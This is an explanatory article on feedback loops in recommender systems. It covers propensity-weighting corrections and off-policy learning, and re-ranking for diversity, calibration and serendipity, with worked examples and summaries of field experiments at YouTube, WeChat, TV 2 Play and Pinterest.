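For the songs, the researchers estimated a separate propensity for each star rating. Suppose the logged data contain 5% of all possible ratings. If five-star ratings make up 20% of the logged ratings but only 5% of ratings for random songs, their propensity is 0.20 × 0.05/0.05 = 0.20. If one-star ratings make up 10% of the logged ratings and 50% of ratings for random songs, their propensity is 0.10 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.01, so each logged one-star rating counts 20 times as much as a five-star one.

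This calculation requires some ratings of randomly chosen items, so the researchers set aside 5% of the test set, about 2,700 ratings. These gave the corrected method information about how often people dislike a random song, which may explain part of its large advantage. For the coats, the researchers estimated propensities without any such ratings, using facts such as the shopper's age group and the coat's colour, and the gain was much smaller. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a platform with no ratings of random items would probably see a gain closer to the one for coats.

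The propensities don't have to be exact. In further tests on the film table, IPS never did worse than the uncorrected average, even with very poor propensity estimates. The paper's error bound also suggests that deliberately overestimating small propensities can help, for the same reason that clipping can.

Chaney and colleagues point out that click data requires a different correction. A recommender trained on clicks has to predict what users will choose, so the operator should correct for what the system showed but not for what users then chose. In a brief trial, weighting raised utility and lowered homogenization, but they give no figures and leave a full study to later work. They advise platforms to at least log information about the recommender along with users' behaviour.

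### Off-policy correction at YouTube

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, which here is a recommendation. Off-policy learning trains a new policy on data collected by other policies. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied propensity weights to one of the many systems that nominate videos for YouTube's home page and side panel. A separate model ranks the nominated videos.

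The first simulation has ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and an old policy that favours the worst ones, showing item 1 in 18% of recommendations and item 10 in only 2%. Without correction, the new policy shows each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. Items 5 and 6 appear most often, item 10 gets 4.5% of recommendations, and the average reward rises only from 4 to 5.5. With correction, the new policy learns to show item 10 every time. Uncorrected retraining would eventually do the same if each round used only the newest data, but after ten rounds item 10 would still get less than half of the recommendations.

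The researchers could not log the true propensities on YouTube. Their data came partly from recommenders they did not control, and some of these were deterministic, meaning they always made the same choice in the same situation. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate how likely the whole mixture of recommenders was to pick each video for a given user. They capped the ratio of new to old probability at about 20. They also ignored that a new policy would give users different viewing histories. This simplification adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance.

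The table shows the results of separate live tests, each against the version in use at the time.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding propensity weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapting the weights to a page of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | Not reported |

With propensity weights, the share of nominations from outside the old model's top ranks almost tripled. The correction therefore weakened the tendency to nominate videos just because earlier systems had nominated them. People also viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues read as a sign of greater enjoyment. But total watch time did not clearly change, so people may have given up on more of the videos they started.

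The larger gain came from a change that has little to do with bias in the log. A policy trained to pick one video puts nearly all its probability on the best candidate and neglects the rest of the page. The researchers multiplied each training update by

K × (1 − π)^(K−1),

where π is the new policy's probability of picking the video and K was 16. The multiplier is about 14 when π is 0.01 and 0.6 when π is 0.2. Training therefore pushes hard on good videos that are unlikely to appear, and eases off once a video is likely to be on the page.

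The tests may have understated the correction's long-term effect. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that A/B tests often favour the system already in use, because its data influence how the new system is trained. At YouTube, the test groups were small and nearly all the training data came from users of the old model. A policy that promoted rarely shown videos would have had little new data about them until YouTube adopted it for everyone.

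### Correcting whole sessions

YouTube's weights correct one recommendation at a time, although earlier recommendations in a session also affect later responses. A full correction divides each recommendation's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios across the session. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten songs, the weight is 2^10, or 1,024. If it is half as likely to choose each song, the weight is 1/1,024.

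In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) compromise by keeping a limited number of these ratios. They trained a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a large public dataset, with a reward of 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the song played. Keeping several ratios led to a higher estimated reward than keeping one. The recommender also had a higher estimated reward than two standard ones, one trained to predict the next song and the other to predict the next song with a positive response.

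The researchers estimated these rewards offline with a doubly robust method, which required estimating both the propensities and listeners' responses from logged data. The method tolerates an error in one of these estimates but not in both, so the ranking of the recommenders still needs a live test.

Few corrections have been tested live. The review by Stoecker and colleagues covers 24 studies up to August 2025. Five of them reweight the data, and two of those five, the YouTube study and a 2022 study of news ranking, include live tests.

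Many newer methods also rely on guesses about exposure. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) tries to estimate, without exposure logs, how people would respond if every item were equally likely to be shown. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume propensity is proportional to a power of an item's popularity, and that choosing suitable propensities remains a major challenge. With a power of 0.5, an item with 10,000 clicks has ten times the propensity of one with 100, so each of its clicks counts a tenth as much. If the system had shown both items equally often and people preferred the first, this correction would create a bias against it.

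### Weights for a system that keeps retraining

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, extend the correction to a recommender that retrains at every step. They argue that past responses influence the next recommendations only through the model the system fitted to them. The operator has that model and can therefore calculate how likely each recommendation was at the time and weight the response accordingly. Their method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), changes only the training weights and works with most existing recommenders.

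One obstacle is that many systems never recommend the same item to a user twice. After the first showing, the propensity is zero and its inverse is infinite. CAFL fills this gap with the user's response from a step at which the propensity was above zero, on the assumption that responses do not change over time. In the simplest case, the system picks one of N user-item pairs at each step and never repeats a pair. If it picked a pair at step s with probability p, the weight of that pair at a later step t is

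N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/((N − s + 1) × p)].

With ten pairs, a pair picked at step 1 has a weight at step 5 of about 5.6 if p was 0.5 and about 32 if p was 0.02, a much smaller gap than between the plain inverse weights of 2 and 50. The weights become more equal as the system tries more pairs, and they are all equal once it has tried every pair, because no data are missing.

The researchers tested CAFL with matrix factorization in two simulated environments, one built from MovieLens ratings and the other from Chaney and colleagues' simulation. In both, CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than uncorrected retraining, though a model trained on randomly chosen items was even more accurate in most cases. In a separate comparison with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reduced it to 1.896. A correction that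 used popularity in place of propensity reduced it only to 1.990.

More accurate predictions did not always reduce homogenization. CAFL reduced the overlap between users' recommendations in the MovieLens environment but increased it in the one from Chaney and colleagues. In that second environment, the model trained on random items also produced more overlap than uncorrected retraining, although its training data contained no feedback. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can sometimes reduce homogenization, and that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback. This result casts doubt on Chaney and colleagues' preliminary finding that weighting lowers homogenization, though the two teams measured overlap differently and may have used different weights.

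### Looking for influence without propensities

Researchers outside a company often have only a table of ratings, with no record of what the system showed users. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to detect a recommender's influence from such a table. They assume that the recommender suggests items similar to those a user already rated highly, that people accept a constant share of the recommendations, and that the recommender has a smaller effect than people's own tastes.

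Under these assumptions, feedback strengthens the patterns that were already strong. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into patterns and measures the strength of each. The observed and true strengths are then related by

observed = true / (1 − α × true²),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the recommender affects ratings. With α at 1, an observed strength of 1 corresponds to a true strength of 0.62, while an observed strength of 0.1 corresponds to 0.099. The method shrinks each pattern accordingly, rebuilds the table, and looks for ratings that have moved out of line with the rest. The table below shows the share of ratings it flagged in some of the datasets.

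| Dataset | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Jester jokes, no recommender | 4 to 5% |
| Music Lab songs, no download counts | 11% |
| Music Lab songs, with download counts | 15% |
| BeerAdvocate reviews | 22% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, three versions | 28 to 38% |

The order is mostly plausible, and the flagged share was higher when Music Lab visitors could see download counts. But the method also flagged 11% of the Music Lab data from visitors who saw no counts, so these percentages can't be taken as the share of ratings that a recommender caused. Sinha and colleagues were surprised that reviews of beer and wine scored higher than reviews of food, and suggest that shared features such as a wine's age may be responsible. They also set α to 1 for every real dataset instead of estimating it. The method may be useful for choosing which datasets to examine more closely, but it relies on a model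 of how recommenders work, whereas IPS needs only the probabilities with which the system made its choices.

### Items the system never showed

IPS requires the old recommender to have had some chance of showing every item the new one might show. A deterministic ranker breaks this condition. Suppose the old system in the first example always showed A and got 300 clicks from 1,000 impressions. The new recommender, which would show A 20% of the time and B 80%, has a true click rate of 0.38. IPS estimates 300 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.06, because the log has no clicks on B. Self-normalization gives 0.30, the click rate of A alone. With a model that predicts 0.35 for B and 0.30 for A, doubly robust estimation gives 0.34, but its estimate for B comes entirely from the model.

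Estimated propensities can hide this problem. Chen et al. and Matveev et al. estimated the old policy with networks that give every item a probability above zero, including items the old system could never have shown. The weights for those items then look reasonable, but the log contains no responses to apply them to.

Chen and colleagues argue that a deterministic system can still supply usable variation, because a system that picks one video at one time and another later is much like one that chooses between them at random. This holds only if whatever causes the switch is unrelated to how the user would respond. Suppose a system shows Ana long films on Fridays, when she has time to watch them, and short clips on other days. If the propensity model doesn't include the day of the week, the corrected data will overstate how much she likes long films on a Tuesday, a problem that randomized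 exposure avoids.

Correcting for exposure does not remove other influences on clicks. If the system showed B only at the bottom of the page, B's low click rate would partly reflect its position, and the operator would also need the probability of each position. Krauth and colleagues also assume that recommending one item does not affect a user's response to the others at the same step. This assumption could easily fail when two similar films appear on one page.

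### Tastes that have already changed

Suppose Ben used to click on half of the comedies and half of the dramas he saw. After months of seeing mostly comedies, he clicks on 70% of comedies and 40% of dramas. The latest log has 630 clicks from 900 comedies and 40 clicks from 100 dramas. IPS correctly estimates his click rates as 0.70 and 0.40. It corrects for showing nine comedies for every drama, but y in the derivation is the response Ben would give at the time of logging, so the estimates describe his tastes at that time.

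Older data alone do not solve the problem. If half of the log came from before the change, the pooled estimates would be 0.60 and 0.45, which would not match Ben's tastes before or after the change. Krauth and colleagues suggest letting the model's parameters vary with time. This would help the model follow Ben's tastes as they change, but it would follow changes that the recommender caused just as closely as any others.

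In principle, weighting whole histories could show what Ben would have come to like with a balanced feed, if the log included people like him who happened to get one. But if the old system showed a comedy 90% of the time and a drama otherwise, a history of 50 comedies and 50 dramas would need a weight of (0.5/0.9)^50 × (0.5/0.1)^50, or more than 10^22, to represent a feed that chose between the two evenly. No platform has a log large enough for that, so the practical way to find out is to give a randomly chosen group a balanced feed from the start. Knowing the result would not change Ben's tastes back, and a recommender trained on his corrected log would still rank comedies above dramas.

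## Ranking for diversity, calibration and serendipity

Accurate scores can still produce a monotonous list, because a recommender usually scores each item on its own. If Ben clicks on 70% of comedies and 40% of dramas, his ten highest-scoring titles may all be comedies. Re-ranking changes the list after scoring, either by favouring items that differ from those already on it or by matching its mix of items to the user's history, a popular method called calibration. In field tests, re-ranking has mostly had small effects on engagement, and in some of them people went on to consume a wider range of items. Its long-run effects are less certain, because the system later trains on the re-ranked lists. Calibration also preserves any narrowing already present in the user's history.

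### Penalizing similar items

Carbonell and Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance in 1998 for ordering search results and summarizing documents. It builds a list one item at a time, always adding the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list.

The operator chooses λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the method leaves the original order unchanged, and lower values penalize similarity more.

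Suppose a page has room for three of four films. A and B are comedies, C is a drama and D is a thriller. The table uses a λ of 0.7.

| Film | Relevance | Similarity to A | Similarity to C | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – | – | Already first | Already first |
| B | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.1 | – | 0.46 | Already second |
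| D | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Ranking by relevance alone would show A, B and C, in that order. Re-ranking shows A, C and B. With λ at 0.5, D would take third place with a score of 0.05 against −0.01 for B, so the page would omit B, the second most relevant film.

A determinantal point process judges the set as a whole. Picture each item as an arrow that is longer if the item is more relevant, with similar items pointing in similar directions. Two arrows mark out a parallelogram and three mark out a slanted box. The method favours sets with a large area or volume, which it calculates as the determinant of a matrix of relevance and similarity. For two items, the determinant is

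(relevance of first)² × (relevance of second)² × (1 − similarity²).

A and B get 0.12, while A and C get 0.39, so the method also prefers the comedy and the drama.

The two methods can disagree about a third item. Suppose the list has a romance and an unrelated comedy, and the next candidate is a romantic comedy exactly halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. Maximal marginal relevance subtracts a penalty for that similarity but may still add the film. In the determinantal process, the third arrow lies in the plane of the other two, so the volume is zero and the film adds nothing.

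WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, has used this kind of re-ranking in Top Stories, a feed with hundreds of millions of users. *Graph Exploration Matters* (2023) argues that items that look different can have a hidden similarity, which shows in the network of links the system uses to find candidates. The WeChat system therefore uses these links when it re-ranks. It also adjusts the amount of variety to how much each user currently wants. In A/B tests, the system increased engagement and revenue.

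### Variety at different stages of the pipeline

Re-ranking can only choose among the candidates it receives. *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users, where a matching stage reduces millions of videos to thousands. Ranking models then reduce these to tens, and re-ranking arranges what is left. If the matching stage finds only comedies for a user, no later stage can offer that user a drama.

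Li and colleagues first examined a month of records from about 66,000 users. The platform sorts videos into more than 300 mid-level categories, and most users saw only a small part of them. Many users saw the same categories in the first week as over the whole month. For most others, the overlap was around 0.7. The researchers take this as a sign that the recommender explores too little. But the first week is part of the month, so an overlap of 0.7 means the later weeks added about 43% more categories, a considerable increase.

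They then tested several methods on more than ten million users. One method judges each video against others in its category. A religious video with a predicted response of 0.15 in a category that averages 0.10 would rank above a film clip with 0.33 in a category that averages 0.30, because it exceeds its category's average by more. Another method penalizes similarity within a sliding window, which imitates how people see a few videos in succession. These two methods did better than exploring new categories, and they worked best when applied at the final ranking stage. The largest gain on any of the main measures of interaction, time spent and diversity was 4.645%.

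### Matching the list to the user's history

Calibration means matching the mix of categories in a recommendation list to the mix in the user's history. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the term to a 2018 paper by Steck, who gives the example of a viewer with 70 romance films and 30 action films in their history. This viewer could reasonably expect a list of about 70% romance and 30% action. A recommender that ranks only by relevance might fill the list with romance, because a romance film is the safer choice for each slot.

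Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a genre's share of the history and q its share of the list, then

divergence = sum over genres of p × ln(p / q̃), where q̃ = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × p.

The small adjustment to q is called smoothing. Without it, the divergence would be infinite whenever the list left out a genre from the user's history. For ten romance films, q̃ is 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action, which gives

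0.7 × ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Seven romance and three action films match the history exactly and score 0.

The system then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × divergence.

Here a higher λ gives more weight to calibration. In the table, each romance film has an assumed relevance of 0.9 and each action film 0.6.

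| Romance and action films | Divergence | Total relevance | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.13 | 9.0 | 3.93 | −0.121 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.15 | 8.7 | 4.28 | 0.736 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.03 | 8.4 | 4.19 | 0.815 |
| 7 and 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 4.05 | 0.810 |

Adding one action film removes most of the divergence, so the best list at λ = 0.5 contains only one. Even at λ = 0.9, the best list has two action films rather than three. Checking every possible list would take too long on a real platform, so most systems add one item at a time, typically from the 100 highest-scoring candidates.

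Calibration can reduce diversity as well as increase it. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that someone who has watched only romance will get only romance, even if the list before calibration included other genres. Old interests can also distort the target, so some calibration methods give more weight to recent choices.

### Calibrated popularity on a Norwegian streaming service

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found only one field test among 53 papers on calibration. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tested calibration on TV 2 Play, a Norwegian broadcaster's streaming service, in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*. Their system sorts films into three popularity levels and matches the mix of levels in each viewer's recommendations to the mix in that viewer's history. They set λ to 0.9 to produce a visible change.

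The usual settings from offline research did not work. Researchers commonly count the top 20% of items as popular, but that threshold classified most TV 2 viewers as lovers of mainstream films, and fewer than 30% of the test group got a different list. Klimashevskaia and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to 5%. They had also re-ranked the top ten films, but most of the changes fell near the end of the row, where few people scrolled, so they switched to re-ranking only the first five.

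The main test ran from December 2022 to March 2023, with more than 10,000 users in each group. In the third phase, the system inserted less popular films at random, regardless of relevance. The last two columns give the number of distinct films.

| Phase | Click rate, control → re-ranked | Change | Films shown, control → re-ranked | Films watched, control → re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as popular | 24.87% → 25.18% | +1.25% | 3,038 → 2,682 | 2,545 → 2,884 |
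| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% → 18.12% | −4.18% | 2,860 → 2,242 | 2,540 → 2,954 |
| Random less popular films | 22.59% → 23.10% | +2.25% | 2,625 → 2,542 | 2,492 → 2,960 |

Only the third result was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach. The figures for the second phase are also inconsistent. A gap of 0.79 percentage points with the reported standard error of 0.16 points should give a test statistic of at least 3.5, but the paper reports 1.59. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that calibration raised or lowered clicks.

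The random films may have done well because people clicked out of curiosity about titles they hadn't seen before, an explanation Klimashevskaia and colleagues consider plausible. If so, the effect could fade as the novelty wears off, and a four-week test might be too short to show this.

In every phase, the re-ranked group was shown fewer distinct films in its recommendations but watched more. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that these viewers found something they liked without scrolling as far. However, the re-ranked group watched more distinct films than it was shown, so the count must include films found elsewhere on the service. The gap was also similar in all three phases (13%, 16% and 19%), although the treatments differed. The groups may have differed in size or viewing habits from the start, which a comparison before the test could have revealed.

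Calibration can also require recommending more popular items. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) found that, on two sets of film ratings and one of beer reviews, a standard recommender mostly suggested items that were too niche for its users. On Foursquare check-ins from Tokyo, the recommender was already well calibrated. Reducing popularity for everyone would therefore move many lists further from users' past choices. The paper's method estimates whether each user's recommendations are too popular or too niche. It improved calibration while leaving the overall popularity of recommendations about the same.

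### What people choose from a varied list

A more diverse list need not produce more diverse choices, because people can ignore the unfamiliar items. At Netflix, concentration fell much more in recommendations than in viewing. Aridor and colleagues warn that an algorithm could spread its recommendations over more titles without finding ones that people want. They cite *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a large field experiment on a more diversified recommender. The Netflix updates aimed at better matching, so the rise in viewing does not show that adding variety for its own sake would have the same effect.

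An experiment at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, is a closer test of deliberate variety. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports on a six-country test of a redesign that balanced the skin tones shown in suggested content. Engagement with previously underrepresented content rose by 15%, and overall activity on the platform did not change. People's own consumption also became more balanced. The change in the underrepresented content's share of engagement depends on where it started. If it had 10% of all engagement before the redesign, a 15% increase would bring it to 11.5%.

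Exposure to novel content and consumption of it can even move in opposite directions. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 2.1 million WeChat users. The algorithm showed users a smaller amount of novel content than their friends shared, but got them to engage with a larger amount. For example, a user who reads 5% of 40 novel articles shared by friends reads two, while a user who reads 10% of 30 novel articles shown by an algorithm reads three. A metric that counts only what appears in the feed would still rate the friends' sharing higher.

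Personalization can also increase variety if it replaces a single selection shown to everybody. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports an A/B test at a traditional news organization in which controlled personalization increased the diversity of content and the share of the catalogue that readers saw, and reduced popularity bias.

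### Recommendations that are relevant and unexpected

A serendipitous recommendation is both relevant and unexpected. For a fan of crime novels, it could be a history of forensic chemistry that they love but would never have looked for. Another crime novel would hardly surprise them, though they may enjoy it, and a beekeeping manual would be unexpected but probably wouldn't interest them.

Measuring serendipity requires an estimate of what the user expected. One approach is to treat an item as unexpected if a simple recommender, such as a bestseller list, would not have suggested it. Suppose four of the ten books on a page are missing from the bestseller list, and the reader enjoys one of those four. The page then scores 1/10. If the measure instead treats a book as unexpected when it falls outside the reader's usual genres, seven of the ten might qualify and the reader might enjoy three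 of them, giving 3/10 for the same experience. Neither measure shows whether the reader was surprised, since they may already have known of a book that the simple recommender missed.

Relevance is also hard to judge for unexpected items. Offline tests usually hide some of a user's past choices and check whether the recommender finds them. A book the reader would never have come across is not among those choices, so recommending it counts as a failure. Live tests record a response, but a click may reflect only curiosity, as the random films at TV 2 suggest. Asking readers whether a book surprised them would help, but few people answer such questions, and their expectations change with every recommendation. The Google experiment that rewarded responses to new topics measured the share of recommendations that were both new to the user and welcome, which is a workable substitute. But a topic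 that counts as new because someone hasn't touched it for a week may still be familiar to them.

### Calibration after many rounds

Calibration matches recommendations to the user's history, which earlier recommendations helped produce. Suppose Ben watches half of the comedies and half of the dramas he is shown, but his history is 90% comedies because the old system showed him little else. A calibrated list of ten gives him nine comedies and one drama. He watches half of each on average, so his new views are again 90% comedies, and so is the next list. Calibration prevents a list of ten comedies, but it doesn't bring him back to an even mix.

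For a new user, chance can determine the mix of genres. Suppose Ana likes both genres equally, has watched one comedy and one drama, and picks at random from calibrated lists. The probability that her next film is a comedy equals the share of comedies in her history. This is Pólya's urn again, with genres in place of songs. In half of all cases, one genre eventually makes up more than three quarters of her viewing.

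A slight preference can also grow until one genre fills almost the whole list. Suppose Ben watches 60% of the dramas he is shown and 50% of the comedies, and the system calibrates each list to what he watched from the previous one. Each round then multiplies the ratio of dramas to comedies by 1.2. Dramas start at 10% of the list and reach 41% after ten rounds, 81% after 20 and over 99% after 40, though his response rates would suggest a mix of about 55% dramas. Calibrating to a longer history would slow this.

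The system could avoid both problems by dividing Ben's views of each genre by the number of times it showed him that genre. The target ratio would then be 0.6 to 0.5, or 55% dramas, whatever the old recommender had shown him. Like propensity corrections, this requires a record of what he was shown and enough showings of each genre. The target would still be based on Ben's current tastes, including any that past recommendations had shaped.

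### Re-ranked lists become training data

Maximal marginal relevance does not depend on the user's past mix of genres, so it can add dramas to a page even if the log contains almost none. Showing them produces new training examples, much as exploration does. If people like film C more than the model predicted, its relevance score rises and it may reach the page without re-ranking.

The new data can also undo the change. In the earlier example, C moved up to second with a relevance of 0.70. Suppose few people click on it, partly because fewer people look at second place than at first, and the model treats every missing click as a sign of dislike. Once C's estimated relevance falls below about 0.54, B returns to second place, even though λ is still 0.7. If the estimate falls further, C may stop appearing among the candidates. An offline test on the original scores would record only the first,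 more varied list.

Few studies follow re-ranking that far. Of the 24 studies in the review by Stoecker and colleagues, only three changed the recommender's output after scoring. The review also cites simulations in which a correction worked at first but failed after further rounds. In the urban simulation of Weng and colleagues, however, the bonus for less visited restaurants was still keeping many venues from losing all their visitors after about three years of weekly retraining.

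Even a temporary change in ranking may have lasting effects. Late-night use rose during the sleep-reminder campaign and stayed higher for weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend judging such interventions by long-term, system-wide measures. If their explanation is right, a two-week test of a diversity rule could miss much of its effect.

Creators also respond to recommendations. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users and creators who influence each other through a recommender, while users also influence their friends. In the model, if the recommender always shows people the creators closest to their own views, creators adapt to the audiences they reach and opinions form clusters. The paper cites earlier work by Lin and colleagues in which standard ways of promoting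 diversity were not enough to prevent polarization in such a system.

Schüepp and colleagues instead let the recommender take account of people in the user's social network. Including more distant people in the network reduces the number of clusters but also lowers satisfaction. Part of this drop follows from how the model defines satisfaction: it measures how close the content is to the user's current opinion, so a user who enjoyed a well-argued opposing view would count as dissatisfied.

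### Variety and what users want

Someone who clicks only on comedies may just like comedies. Re-ranking for diversity then replaces a film they would have enjoyed with one the operator thinks they should try. It also lets the operator decide which differences matter, since a list can vary in genre but not in language or political outlook. On this view, a platform should not treat a narrow taste as a fault, and people who want variety can search for it.

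The usual reply is that clicks only partly reflect what people want. They also depend on what the system showed and where it placed each item, so a category that rarely appears gets few clicks even from people who would enjoy it. The Pinterest result supports this, because people engaged more with underrepresented content once they saw more of it, and overall activity did not fall.

But the preferences missing from an incomplete record may not be for variety. Ben may have no hidden interest in documentaries. The operator can test this by showing him a few prominently, and stop if he keeps ignoring them. If the operator would continue however Ben responded, his preferences are no longer the reason for the variety.

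Platforms also pursue variety for reasons other than users' unexpressed tastes. Tech Policy Press' *What Is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It* quotes several. TikTok says it mixes in videos outside people's expressed preferences to help them discover new categories, which is a claim about users that clicks and surveys can test. It also avoids showing a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness. Some people would probably click on every video in such a series, so the case for breaking it up depends on preventing harm rather than predicting clicks. Spotify's aims include spreading listening across more artists, which mainly benefits the artists. If listeners keep skipping the songs, an appeal to their unexpressed preferences does not justify continuing to recommend them.
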